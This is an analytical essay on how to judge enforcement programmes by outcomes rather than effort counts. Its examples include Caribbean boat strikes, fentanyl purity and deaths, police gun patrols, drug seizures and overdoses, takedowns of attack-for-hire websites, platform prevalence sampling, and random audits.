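Since 2 September 2025 the US military has destroyed boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. By 30 November 2026 it had destroyed at least 81 vessels and killed at least 249 people, according to a CNN analysis in Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* put the deaths at at least 246. The administration has not published evidence that the boats were carrying drugs, so outsiders cannot treat the number of vessels as a count of confirmed shipments.

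President Trump said in July 2026 that the campaign had cut drugs arriving by sea by 97%, and he has also given the figure as 98.2%. Alex Horton, one of the *Washington Post* reporters who investigated the claim, said in KIOS's *Boat strikes have not reduced drug smuggling into the U.S., DEA finds* (2026) that it seemed to come from spikes in interdiction in the summer of 2025, before the strikes began. If so, the figure compares detected traffic at sea with an unusual few months and does not measure how much cocaine reached the United States.

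Officials also say that the strikes have deprived traffickers of $1.5 billion in cocaine. Mint's *Why US airstrikes are failing to stop the global cocaine boom*, a *Wall Street Journal* story from October 2026, reports that figure and a Miami wholesale price of about $16,500 a kilogram. At that price, $1.5 billion would buy about 91 tonnes, less than 3% of the 3,300 tons Colombian laboratories produce in a year. If officials used a street price of $80 a gram, the same sum would buy about 19 tonnes.

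The DEA's own analysts concluded that the strikes had not reduced the supply of cocaine, an assessment made public by The Washington Post's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026). According to Horton, prices in the United States rose briefly while traffickers worked out what was happening. Once they had learned how US forces operated and reorganised their shipments, price and availability returned to their earlier levels. The risks-and-prices theory predicts such a rise, but this one lasted only until smugglers found safer ways to move the drug. Evaluators who looked only at the first few months might have judged the campaign a success.

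The evidence on purity supports the same conclusion. Pentagon officials told senators at a closed briefing in June that cocaine seized in the target areas was still very pure, according to a *Post* account relayed in *US military strikes on small boats in Caribbean, Eastern Pacific* (Turan, 2026). The account comes from a single congressional aide, and the DEA has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot check the methods behind either finding.

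The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the operation was fulfilling its purpose to "detect, disrupt and dismantle" terrorist organisations and their trafficking networks. This does not address the finding on supply. The White House's claim that the strikes had discouraged smuggling was more relevant, but if fear had reduced the amount of cocaine arriving, buyers should be paying more for it. Francis Donovan, the general in charge of the strikes, was more candid when a senator asked him in March for evidence that they were weakening the cartels. Reason's *The Least Surprising Headline Ever* (2026) quotes him as saying that he could not provide measures of effectiveness.

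*Reason* also summarises *New York Times* data on the first eight months of the campaign. Cocaine cost $60 to $100 a gram in many American cities, about the same as before. Samples contained an average of 1.3 to 1.5 adulterants in 2026, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for much of 2025, so dealers did not seem to be diluting their cocaine more to make it last. Border officers seized 47,800 pounds of cocaine in those eight months, up from 43,300 in the eight months before.

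The seizure figures are the weakest part of this case. *Reason* assumes that officers kept catching about the same share of the cocaine, so that more seizures would mean more cocaine arriving. But traffickers were moving from speedboats to overland routes and cargo ships, where border officers may have had a better chance of finding the drug, so seizures could have risen with no increase in supply. The evidence from the steady street price and the lack of extra adulterants does not depend on the share that officers caught.

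By October the wholesale evidence looked worse for the campaign. The Miami price of $16,500 was at least 25% below its historical range of $22,000 to $25,000, and purity remained high. UN researchers also found that Colombia was producing more cocaine than ever, so the most likely explanation is that supply had grown. The low price is consistent with the DEA's finding of no change since the strikes began, because much of the fall in price may have come earlier.

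Prices might have fallen even further without the strikes, since production was rising anyway. US officials who acknowledge that huge quantities still get through told the *Journal* that the strikes cost traffickers money and stop some shipments. They may be right, but a cost that is large for a smuggler can have little effect on the price a buyer pays. One smuggler described offers of about $54,000 for a run. If a crew of three each earned that much for moving 100 kilograms, and fear of the strikes doubled their pay, the added cost would be $1,620 a kilogram. That is about 10% of the Miami price but only 2% of a street price of $80 a gram. The increase would be smaller still if averaged over all cocaine, including what travels by other routes.

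### The fall in fentanyl deaths

Several indicators for fentanyl changed as they would in a shortage. US deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov and colleagues (2026) argue that a major disruption in the illicit trade sharply reduced deaths, and that action by the Chinese government may have caused the disruption.

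The study combined government data with Reddit posts. The purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in mid-2023 to 11% by the end of 2024, seizures declined, and users increasingly wrote about a fentanyl "drought". The comparison with Canada is perhaps the study's best argument. As Caulkins explains in CISSM's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, a University of Maryland press release, the two countries had very different policies, but deaths and indicators of supply fell in both. A shortage of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, many of which come from China, could explain this better than a change in American policing or treatment.

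Anyone who judged enforcement by the amount seized would have seen the decline in seizures as a failure. Public health researchers, however, often use seizures to estimate supply, and if seizures track the amount in circulation, a decline is good news. Zibbell, Aldridge and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Law Enforcement Seizures of Heroin, Fentanyl, and Carfentanil*, used seizures in Ohio as a proxy for the supply of opioids, a practice that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had endorsed.

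Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed challenge in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. They reconstructed the purity series from a DEA chart and compared it with monthly death rates in four regions. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen and then fallen with purity.

| | Purity, July 2022 to September 2023 | Deaths, same period | Purity, October 2023 to September 2024 | Deaths, same period |
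|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | +102% | −20% | −55% | −49% |
| Midwest | +102% | −45% | −55% | −48% |
| South | +102% | −15% | −55% | −47% |
| West | +102% | +9% | −55% | −44% |

The purity columns are the same for every region because the DEA chart gives only a national figure. While national purity doubled, deaths rose only in the West, and in the Midwest they fell by almost half. Purity then fell, and deaths fell in every region over the same period.

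Two series that both decline over a year will be correlated whether or not one affects the other. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrated this with inflation and consumer sentiment, which have no obvious pharmacological effect on overdoses. Vangelov and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Inflation had a correlation with deaths of 0.63, and sentiment had one of −0.73. Both correlations changed sign after Dasgupta and colleagues adjusted for trends and for each month's similarity to the one before. The correlation of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that purity affected deaths.

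The purity data may also be unreliable. In 2023 the DEA's sampling shifted towards seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy. This temporary change in what the laboratories tested could explain some of the rise in purity and some of the fall that followed. The samples were also uneven across regions, with 44% of the powder tested in 2023 coming from the South and only 14% from the West.

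This criticism weakens both the original paper and the test that Dasgupta and colleagues used against it. If the doubling of purity was partly an artefact, the fact that deaths did not rise with it is weak evidence about the effect of real changes in purity. Even under their own method, month-to-month changes in purity predicted changes in deaths in the Northeast and Midwest during the decline, after an adjustment meant to remove shared trends. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that broader post-pandemic trends may explain this, which is possible, but the adjustment was designed to remove such trends. With only 12 to 15 months in each period, the models could easily have missed real effects or found false ones.

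Evidence from Chicago does not rely on the DEA's samples. Giangrande and Swartz (2026), in *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, analysed urine tests from 339 people entering one treatment programme. Among those who tested positive, fentanyl concentrations were 54% lower in 2024 than in 2023, and 72% lower in 2025. Concentrations of morphine, which the body produces from heroin, hardly changed, so patients do not seem to have cut down on opioids in general. Most of the patients were Black, their average age was 57, and nearly all sniffed their drugs, so they may not represent users elsewhere. But the results make it harder to attribute the fall in purity to DEA sampling.

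A fall in purity can have several causes. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that dealers could be selling as many bags and pills as before, with less fentanyl in each. The same number of bags at half the strength would still contain half the fentanyl, so the objection matters less for overdoses than for deciding who deserves the credit. Producers may have diluted the drug because they lacked ingredients, but Giangrande and Swartz also mention reports that Mexican trafficking groups tightened their control of production to stabilise prices and attract less police attention.

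Other explanations for the fall in overdose deaths do not involve supply. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a forthcoming commentary in which Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal argue that deaths rose above their long-term trend during the pandemic and have since been returning to it. The pandemic may also have killed many of the people at highest risk, leaving fewer to die afterwards. Dasgupta and colleagues point to wider use of naloxone (which reverses opioid overdoses), better access to treatment, a move from injecting to smoking, and fewer new users. They note that deaths involving stimulants also fell, which a fentanyl shortage alone would not fully explain, although many people take both.

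The timing fits more than one cause. Some states reached their peak as early as 2021, so the supposed shock of mid-2023 cannot have started the decline there, but it could have steepened it. The closest precedent is the Australian heroin shortage of 2000. Reuter told *Filter* that it brought substantial benefits even though methamphetamine use increased soon afterwards. Even if a shortage explains much of the American decline, drug seizures at the US border would have contributed little if control of chemicals in China caused the shortage.

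Local samples of the drugs people buy would provide a better test than a national average. Services that test drugs for users in British Columbia supply such data, and Dasgupta and colleagues report an analysis of them by Tobias and colleagues. Each extra percentage point of fentanyl concentration was associated with 0.072 more deaths per 100,000 people, but the estimates for 16 health districts ranged from −0.024 to 0.171. Stronger fentanyl seems to kill more people on average, but the effect varies too much from place to place for one national purity figure to show how many lives a shortage saved.

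## Harm rates and the programme's share in changing them

Prices and purity can show that less of a drug is reaching buyers, but most enforcement exists to prevent deaths, injuries or losses. To judge a programme by these harms, evaluators need a harm rate and an estimate of how much of any change in that rate the programme caused.

### Building a harm rate

Suppose the warehouses in a region record 800 injuries over 40 million hours of work in one year and 900 injuries over 50 million hours in the next. The total rises, but the rate falls from 20 injuries per million hours to 18.

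The simple injury rate counts a sprained wrist and a lost hand equally. If it falls from 20 injuries per million hours to 18, but the average time off work per injury rises from five days to seven, the severity-weighted rate rises 26%, from 100 days lost per million hours to 126. Any weighting requires a judgement about how many minor injuries equal a serious one, so it helps to publish both rates.

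The exposed population should be the people who could suffer the harm, but data on them are often missing. *The Kansas City Gun Experiment* (Sherman, Shaw and Rogan, 1995), a study of police patrols in Missouri, reported gun crimes per 1,000 residents of a police beat. But two-thirds of the people arrested there for carrying guns lived elsewhere. If fewer outsiders had visited the area, gun crime per resident could have fallen without the streets becoming any safer for the people on them.

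The rate also has to cover the period in which the programme could have had an effect. A patrol might deter a shooting the same night, while the arrest of a wholesaler might take weeks to affect drug users. Measuring over a short period can miss a delayed effect, while measuring over a long one mixes a brief effect with months of unrelated events.

### The comparison and the problem of displacement

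Even when a harm rate is well constructed, a fall in it might have happened without the programme. Researchers estimate what would have happened without it by comparing the programme's results with those from other workplaces, areas or periods.

Displacement can distort the comparison. Suppose two districts each have 100 robberies a month, and patrols in the first district displace 20 robberies to the second, leaving 80 in the first and 120 in the second. A researcher who uses the second district as the comparison will find 40 fewer robberies in the patrolled district, although the two districts still have 200 in total. If the 20 robberies move to a third district instead, the comparison will show a fall of 20, although the city's total has not changed.

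### Random inspections of workplaces

Safety inspectors usually visit dangerous workplaces, so the workplaces they inspect tend to have more injuries than those they don't. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, one federal programme picks workplaces with injury rates two to four times the US average. Simply comparing injury rates at inspected and uninspected workplaces would make the programme's inspections look harmful.

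Random selection removes this bias because it is no more likely to pick dangerous sites than safe ones. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. According to a U.S. Department of Labor review of the paper, the study compared changes over time in the two groups, which also allows for any difference in their starting levels.

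Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The average cost per injury was therefore about 19% lower, so the inspections may have prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones. The cost figure is probably less certain than the injury figure, since a few very expensive claims can change it greatly.

A 9% effect is hard to detect even with 818 workplaces. Suppose the uninspected group had 1,000 injuries and the inspected group had 910. If injuries were independent events, two equally dangerous groups of that size would differ by more than 86 injuries about one time in 20, so a gap of 90 would barely be distinguishable from chance. A trial with half as many workplaces could easily have missed the same effect.

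The effort measure here is the number of inspections, 409, which would have been the same even if they had prevented no injuries. Wilson put workplace safety inspection among the jobs whose results managers can hardly observe. Random selection made the average result observable, although nobody could tell which workers had escaped injury because of an inspection.

Random assignment does not by itself detect displacement. An inspected employer could hand its most dangerous jobs to a contractor outside the study, and injuries in those jobs would no longer be counted. Levine and his colleagues found no effect on employment, which makes a large transfer of work less likely. The study could also understate the benefit of inspections, if managers in the comparison group heard about a neighbour's inspection and fixed their own machines.

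### Gun patrols in Kansas City

For 29 weeks from July 1992, police in Kansas City sent extra patrols to look for guns in a beat where the homicide rate was about 20 times the national average. Two cars with two officers each patrolled from 7 p.m. to 1 a.m. and did not answer ordinary calls. For comparison, Sherman and colleagues chose a beat several miles away with almost the same number of drive-by shootings the year before.

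| Area | Gun crimes in the 29 weeks before | Gun crimes during the patrols | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolled beat | 169 | 86 | −49% |
| Comparison beat | 184 | 192 | +4% |
| Seven adjoining beats combined | 764 | 816 | +7% |
| Rest of the city | 3,242 | 3,193 | −2% |

If gun crime in the patrolled beat had also risen by 4%, it would have reached about 176, so the estimated effect is 90 fewer gun crimes, or 51%. Treating each crime as an independent event gives a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 65%. The real uncertainty is greater because shootings often lead to other shootings and gun crime in any beat fluctuates over time. In the comparison beat and the seven adjoining beats, which had no extra patrols, the changes ranged from a 25% fall to a 33% rise. The patrolled beat's 49% fall is well outside that range.

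Only one beat was patrolled, though, so anything else that happened there at the same time could explain the result. Gun crime began to fall in June, a month before the patrols started. Officers had just finished knocking on 1,410 doors to tell residents about a crackdown on gun carrying, and Sherman and colleagues thought that either these visits or chance could explain the early fall. The team had also chosen to target gun crime because the beat had so many shootings, so some regression to the mean is likely.

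When the money for the patrols ran out in early 1993, gun crime gradually rose for five months. It fell again after the patrols resumed, although less consistently. This makes the patrols a more convincing explanation, since a coincidence would have had to happen repeatedly to produce that pattern. Even so, the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions *Program Profile* (2024) rates the programme only as "Promising" and notes that the rating rests on one study. That rating seems about right.

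The evidence on displacement is less reassuring than Sherman and colleagues suggest. They found no significant change over the 29 weeks in any of the seven adjoining beats. Together, however, those beats had 52 more gun crimes than before, while the patrolled beat had 83 fewer. Chance could easily account for the whole increase, but the numbers are too small to rule out that most of the 83 crimes had moved to the adjoining beats. When the researchers compared a full year before with a full year after, though, gun crime had fallen significantly in two of the adjoining beats, so the patrols may have helped some of the surrounding area.

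Offenders may also have changed weapons. The patrols had no detectable effect on the total number of violent offences, which should have fallen if gun crimes halved and nothing replaced them. The total may have varied too much for the fall to be detectable. If attackers did switch to knives or fists, a severity-weighted measure would probably still have improved, since homicides in the beat fell significantly.

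The effort measure would have correctly suggested an improvement, since guns seized in the patrolled beat rose from 46 to 76 and gun crime fell. But the extra patrols found only 29 guns in a city with perhaps 100,000 handguns, so removing those guns was probably not the main cause of the fall. Sherman and colleagues considered deterrence more plausible, because the patrols also involved 3,186 arrests, traffic citations and other encounters. They calculated that the programme prevented more than two gun crimes for every gun seized, but a department that collected 29 guns in some other way would have no reason to expect the same benefit.

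### Drug seizures and nearby overdoses

In Indianapolis, overdoses were more common than expected around the places where police had just seized drugs. Ray, Korzeniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis Exploring the Effect of Law Enforcement Drug Market Disruptions*, matched 2,110 opioid seizures in 2020 and 2021 with 1,171 overdose deaths by date and location. They treated every confiscated item as a separate seizure, so one police operation could produce several. They counted the deaths within a set distance and number of days of each seizure, then shuffled the seizure dates 200 times, keeping the locations fixed, and counted again. The shuffled counts show how many deaths to expect if the timing of seizures and overdoses were unrelated, while allowing for some neighbourhoods always having more of both.

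Ray and colleagues found 23.6 deaths per 100 seizures within 500 metres and 21 days, while shuffling gave 18.0 to 22.7. The observed figure is about 16% above the middle of that range. They also report that deaths within 500 metres and seven days were double the expected number, which is hard to reconcile with the 21-day result. If the roughly 20 expected deaths per 100 seizures were spread evenly over the 21 days, about seven would fall in the first seven, and doubling them would add another seven. But the whole 21 days had only about three more deaths than expected. Either the remaining two weeks had unusually few deaths or the reported doubling overstates the increase.

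The basic count includes overdoses shortly before a seizure, so the researchers also subtracted the overdoses before each seizure from those after it. Overdose deaths rose after opioid seizures by more than chance would explain, but nonfatal overdoses did so only within 100 metres and seven days of a seizure.

The effort measure would have shown 2,110 items of suspected opioids taken off the street. Ray and colleagues suggest that these seizures could do harm because people who lose their usual supply soon lose some of their tolerance, and withdrawal then pushes them to buy from a stranger whose drugs may be stronger. *Using ADAM Data to Investigate the Effectiveness of Law Enforcement* (Rhodes, Hunt and colleagues, 2007) had found that major drug busts in ten urban counties barely changed consumption, apparently because buyers made do with less pure drugs. That fits the idea that people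 switch suppliers rather than stop, but the data came from 2000 to 2003, before fentanyl made an unfamiliar supply so dangerous.

The association could have other causes. Police may go where overdoses are already increasing, or a busy new dealer may attract both police and overdoses. Season could also contribute, because seizures and overdoses are both less common in winter, and shuffling dates across two years doesn't account for this. Humphrey, Schwab and colleagues, in *Overdose as a complex contagion*, adjusted for season and neighbourhood deprivation, using a model in which one overdose can raise the chance of another nearby. In this model, a seizure within 250 metres in the previous three days multiplied that contagion effect by 2.62 (95% interval 1.87 to 3.67). They studied the same city and years as Ray and colleagues, so their paper checks the method but doesn't add an independent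 case.

In *Law Enforcement Drug Seizures and Opioid-Involved Overdose Mortality*, Kral, Humphrey and colleagues (2025) applied the contagion model to a new location, San Francisco, using about 2,700 seizures and 1,833 opioid deaths.

| Distance and time after a seizure | Risk ratio for fatal opioid overdose | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres, 1 day | 1.74 | 1.06 to 2.83 |
| 100 metres, 7 days | 1.27 | 1.11 to 1.46 |
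| 500 metres, 1 day | 1.29 | 1.20 to 1.39 |
| 500 metres, 7 days | 1.12 | 1.10 to 1.14 |

The association weakens with distance and time, as expected if seizures cause overdoses. These ratios apply only to the contagion part of the model, so 1.74 does not mean that a seizure raises all nearby deaths by 74%. The same pattern in a second city is useful evidence, but Bradley Ray co-wrote all three papers, and no independent team has repeated the work yet. The pattern could also appear in both cities because police activity and overdoses both follow the drug market.

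Studies that count overdoses within small circles around drug seizures miss any displacement beyond those circles. If a buyer crosses the city to find a new dealer and overdoses there, these studies do not count the overdose, so the harm could be larger than they estimate. *Arrests and the Opioid Epidemic* found that arrests in Chicago for possessing synthetic narcotics were associated with more overdose callouts in both the same community and neighbouring ones. Studies of small circles also miss any lives that enforcement saves elsewhere, for example by deterring people across the city from starting to use opioids.

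In *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026) studied Oregon and Washington, where drug arrests fell sharply after decriminalisation. They compared each state with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path beforehand, and estimate about 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington from 2021 to 2023. Fentanyl was spreading on the west coast in the same years, which makes the comparison difficult, but the increase remained when they used alternative measures of fentanyl supply.

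Both findings could be true. Seizing a dealer's stock might endanger his customers for a week, while the threat of arrest might discourage drug use over several years. The local studies are therefore a good reason to warn health services after a seizure, but a poor basis for estimating what would happen if police stopped seizing drugs.

### Takedowns of attack-for-hire websites

A distributed denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. They seized 13 more addresses in May 2023.

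The attacks were worldwide, so no untouched area could serve as a comparison. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, instead used an interrupted time series, which predicts what would have happened from the past behaviour of the same series. In simplified form, their model was:

log(expected weekly attacks) = trend + season + b × takedown

The takedown term equals one in the weeks when the researchers thought the intervention was having an effect and zero otherwise. The proportional change in attacks is e^b − 1, so an estimate of −0.4991 for b means 39% fewer attacks than expected from the trend and season. Vu and colleagues applied the model to four datasets, two of them from honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attackers' attempts to use them. The table gives their estimates as percentages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

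| Source of attack counts | First takedown | Second takedown | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −39% (−62 to −3) | +27% (−27 to +121) | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% (−63 to −13) | −33% (−58 to +9) | +24% |
| Netscout network alerts, UDP attacks | −16% (−26 to −4) | +3% (−10 to +17) | −18% |
| Booters' own figures | −13% (−20 to −5) | 0% (−9 to +9) | −9% |

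UDP attacks exploit a simple internet protocol and are typical of booters. In Netscout's data, attacks using another protocol, TCP, also fell after the first takedown, from about 300,000 a week to 240,000, but this was roughly the fall expected from the trend and season. This suggests that the police action affected booters in particular.

The last column shows a serious problem with these estimates. Police tend to time these operations for Christmas, when gaming and attacks on gamers increase. In two of the four datasets, the model also shows a fall of about the same size the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate may combine the effects of the takedown and the holiday, and treat it as an upper bound. They also chose the start and length of the effect partly by testing what fitted the data, which makes a significant result more likely.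 The first takedown probably reduced attacks, since all four datasets show a fall, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

The effect lasted at most about six weeks. Seizure counts would have been a misleading guide to its size, because police took 62 addresses in the two operations, compared with 15 in a similar operation in 2018. Web traffic would have been misleading too. Just over half of the booters seized in the first operation came back, typically within a day, and their new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, but attacks still recovered. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both takedowns, and new small ones appeared.

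The design handled this kind of displacement well because it counted attacks regardless of which booter launched them. The researchers could also see customers looking for a replacement, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried more than one of them. The attack counts would still miss a move to methods that neither the honeypots nor Netscout's customers could detect.

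The 2018 operation had a similar result. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied five months of traffic through a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary reduction in attacks. One of the 15 booters soon returned at a new address.

A cheaper programme had a longer effect without seizing anything. Vu and colleagues describe earlier research on British police adverts that warned people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. The adverts ran for about six months from December 2017 and cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise, and the difference disappeared soon after the adverts ended. The programme would not have appeared in a count of domains seized and people arrested. However, the adverts reached people in Britain, while the researchers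 counted attacks on Britain. If some British customers switched to foreign targets, the adverts would have looked more effective than they were.

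## Estimating violations that go undetected

The decoy servers recorded denial-of-service attacks whether or not the police knew who was behind them. Most programmes have no such record and need another source for either the number of attempted violations or the probability of detection. The less that source relies on ordinary enforcement, the better suited it is to estimating what enforcement misses.

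### Sampling what people see

Prevalence is the share of all items or interactions that are violations, whether or not anyone detected them. The simplest way to estimate it is to check a random sample of items. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, samples views (occasions when a post appeared on someone's screen) and calculates the share that showed content breaking its rules. Facebook (2019) explained that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. The estimate includes posts that the company removed too late, left up by mistake or never found.

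Removal figures leave out the posts nobody found. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. A scam advert that no user reported and Meta never noticed affects neither number. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that its own early detection rate, then over 97%, had the same limitation, and called prevalence its most important metric.

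The latest prevalence figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Content | Share of views, Q4 2025 | Share of views, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta attributes the fall in nudity to language models that caught violations it had been missing, and the rise in violent content to real-world events. If it is right about violent content, prevalence rose without enforcement getting worse.

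Removals and prevalence can rise together, so a higher removal count alone doesn't show progress. Meta (2026) acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of daily users that were fake rose from 4% to 5%.

YouTube also has reviewers check a sample of views to estimate its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. The first rate it published, in YouTube (2021), was 0.16% to 0.18%, down more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. By then it had removed over 83 million videos since its first enforcement report in 2018, but that total doesn't show whether viewers were seeing more violations or fewer. Removal counts and the violative view rate also cover different content. Google's *Transparency Report* lists 4.8 million channels removed in a single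 quarter, along with their 54.2 million videos. Such channels are often devoted to spam, which the violative view rate excludes.

A random sample represents only the places it is drawn from. Meta's sample covers more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram but no private messages, so if abuse moved into private chats, it would appear to have stopped. Prevalence also depends on the rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that YouTube's rate rose slightly when it tightened its gambling policy in 2025, because some videos that had been acceptable now counted as violations. A company could likewise lower its prevalence by loosening its rules.

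Measuring how common rare violations are requires very large samples. A company choosing views purely at random would have to check more than a million of them to measure a prevalence of 0.075% to within 0.005 percentage points. Meta reduces the work by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely, and it publishes only an upper limit on prevalence for the rarest kinds.

Pinterest uses software to score each item for risk and samples riskier items more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how to correct the resulting bias by giving an item that was ten times as likely to be sampled one-tenth the weight. Inaccurate risk scores then make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, provided every item has some chance of selection.

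Few companies publish such estimates. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) identified only three that do, Facebook, YouTube and Snap, and found Facebook's exact method unclear.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

As with automated flags, a few mistakes by reviewers can badly distort the estimate when violations are rare. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that reviewers label as violations, and specificity is the share of harmless items that they label as harmless. If both are known, the true prevalence is:

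true prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers label 1.2% of a sample as violations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99:

(0.012 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.25%

In 10,000 items there would be about 25 violations, and the reviewers would find 20 of them. They would also wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,975 harmless items as violations, so five-sixths of the items they flagged would be harmless.

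The corrected prevalence is very sensitive to the estimate of specificity. It doubles to about 0.5% if specificity is 0.992 and falls to zero if specificity is 0.988. If the company had estimated specificity by giving reviewers 1,000 harmless items, of which they got ten wrong, the 95% interval for specificity would run from about 0.982 to 0.995, and the true prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.9%.

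Pinterest now uses a language model to label its samples. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if a violation makes up 0.1% of views, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would nearly double its measured prevalence. They therefore adjust the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives, and check its labels against those of human experts. They draw the test items from the same random sample, because the model may make more mistakes on risky or popular content than on an easy test set. Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels confidential, so outsiders can't check how well this works.

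Meta's figures show how much labelling can affect measured prevalence. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and procedures for reviewers. The two ranges do not overlap because they account for sampling error but not labelling error. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) also attributes a rise in the measured level of violent content on Facebook in 2024 to better training.

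In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. Some of the changes in reported prevalence between late 2025 and mid-2026 may therefore come from the new tools. Meta could find out how much by labelling one old sample with both methods.

### Covert tests and random searches

Covert testers can measure the detection probability directly by committing pretend violations and recording how many are caught. Suppose airport screeners find 6,000 guns in passengers' bags in a year, and testers try to carry dummy guns through the checkpoints 200 times. If the screeners find 160 of the dummies, the detection probability is 0.8, and passengers probably brought about 7,500 guns, of which 1,500 got through. If they find only 40, the same annual count implies 30,000 guns, of which 24,000 got through.

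This calculation assumes that the dummies are as hard to find as the real guns. A passenger who forgot about a pistol in his bag has not hidden it, whereas a tester probably has, so combining the test result with the annual count could greatly exaggerate the number missed. The test is a better measure of how well screeners would detect a determined attacker, who would also hide the weapon. Attackers are so rare that they barely affect the annual count, so the test result is more useful by itself, though it is worthless if someone warns the screeners.

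Searching real travellers at random avoids the problem of unrealistic dummies. *Five Methods for Measuring Unobserved Events* (Whitley, 2012) describes how US border officers randomly chose 12,000 passengers a year at each of the 19 largest international airports for a more thorough examination. They did the same at the 25 largest land crossings. They were looking for smuggled drugs, weapons and other serious violations that the ordinary check had missed.

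If the officers found 12 such violations among 12,000 passengers at an airport with 10 million arrivals a year, the ordinary check would be missing about 10,000 a year. With sampling error alone, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5,000 to 17,000. The estimate would also be too low if the thorough examination missed some violations.

### Random audits

Tax inspectors usually audit the returns that look suspicious. Suppose 10% of returns look suspicious and 60% of those understate the tax due, compared with 10% of the rest. Someone who looked only at the audits would conclude that 60% of taxpayers underpay, when the true figure is 15%.

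The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some returns at random to estimate the tax gap, which is the tax that people owe but do not pay on time. According to Whitley, the IRS used to examine about 45,000 individuals every few years, and in 2007 it switched to 13,000 every year to follow trends more closely.

Even in random audits, auditors miss some income, such as cash wages or money in a foreign account, so these audits tend to underestimate the tax gap. A sample of tax returns also leaves out people who never filed one. A few very rich taxpayers may account for much of the unpaid tax, but a simple random sample of 13,000 would include only about 13 people from the top 0.1% of earners. An agency can sample very rich taxpayers more heavily and then reduce their weight in the estimate, as Pinterest does with risky posts.

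Comparing two sets of existing records can sometimes replace an audit. Whitley's example is people who stay in the United States after their visas expire. The government knows when each visitor is due to leave, and airlines and shipping companies know who left, so comparing their lists shows who is overdue. A visitor who left by driving to Canada would wrongly appear to have stayed.

### Asking victims and users

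Surveys can find crimes that nobody reported to the police. The US National Crime Victimization Survey interviewed about 40,000 households twice a year when Whitley described it, and asked about offences such as burglary, robbery and assault. The method works less well for drug sales, where neither party thinks of himself as a victim, and for fraud that the victim has not noticed. Even a large survey will find few victims of a rare crime.

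Surveys can be just as useful for finding out whether people are obeying a ban. Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The number of accounts removed is an effort measure and doesn't show how many children have stopped using the platforms. If a million children had two accounts each and the platforms removed one from each child, they could report a million removals even though every child still had an account. Children can also open new accounts with a false age, and some of the removed accounts may have been abandoned years earlier.

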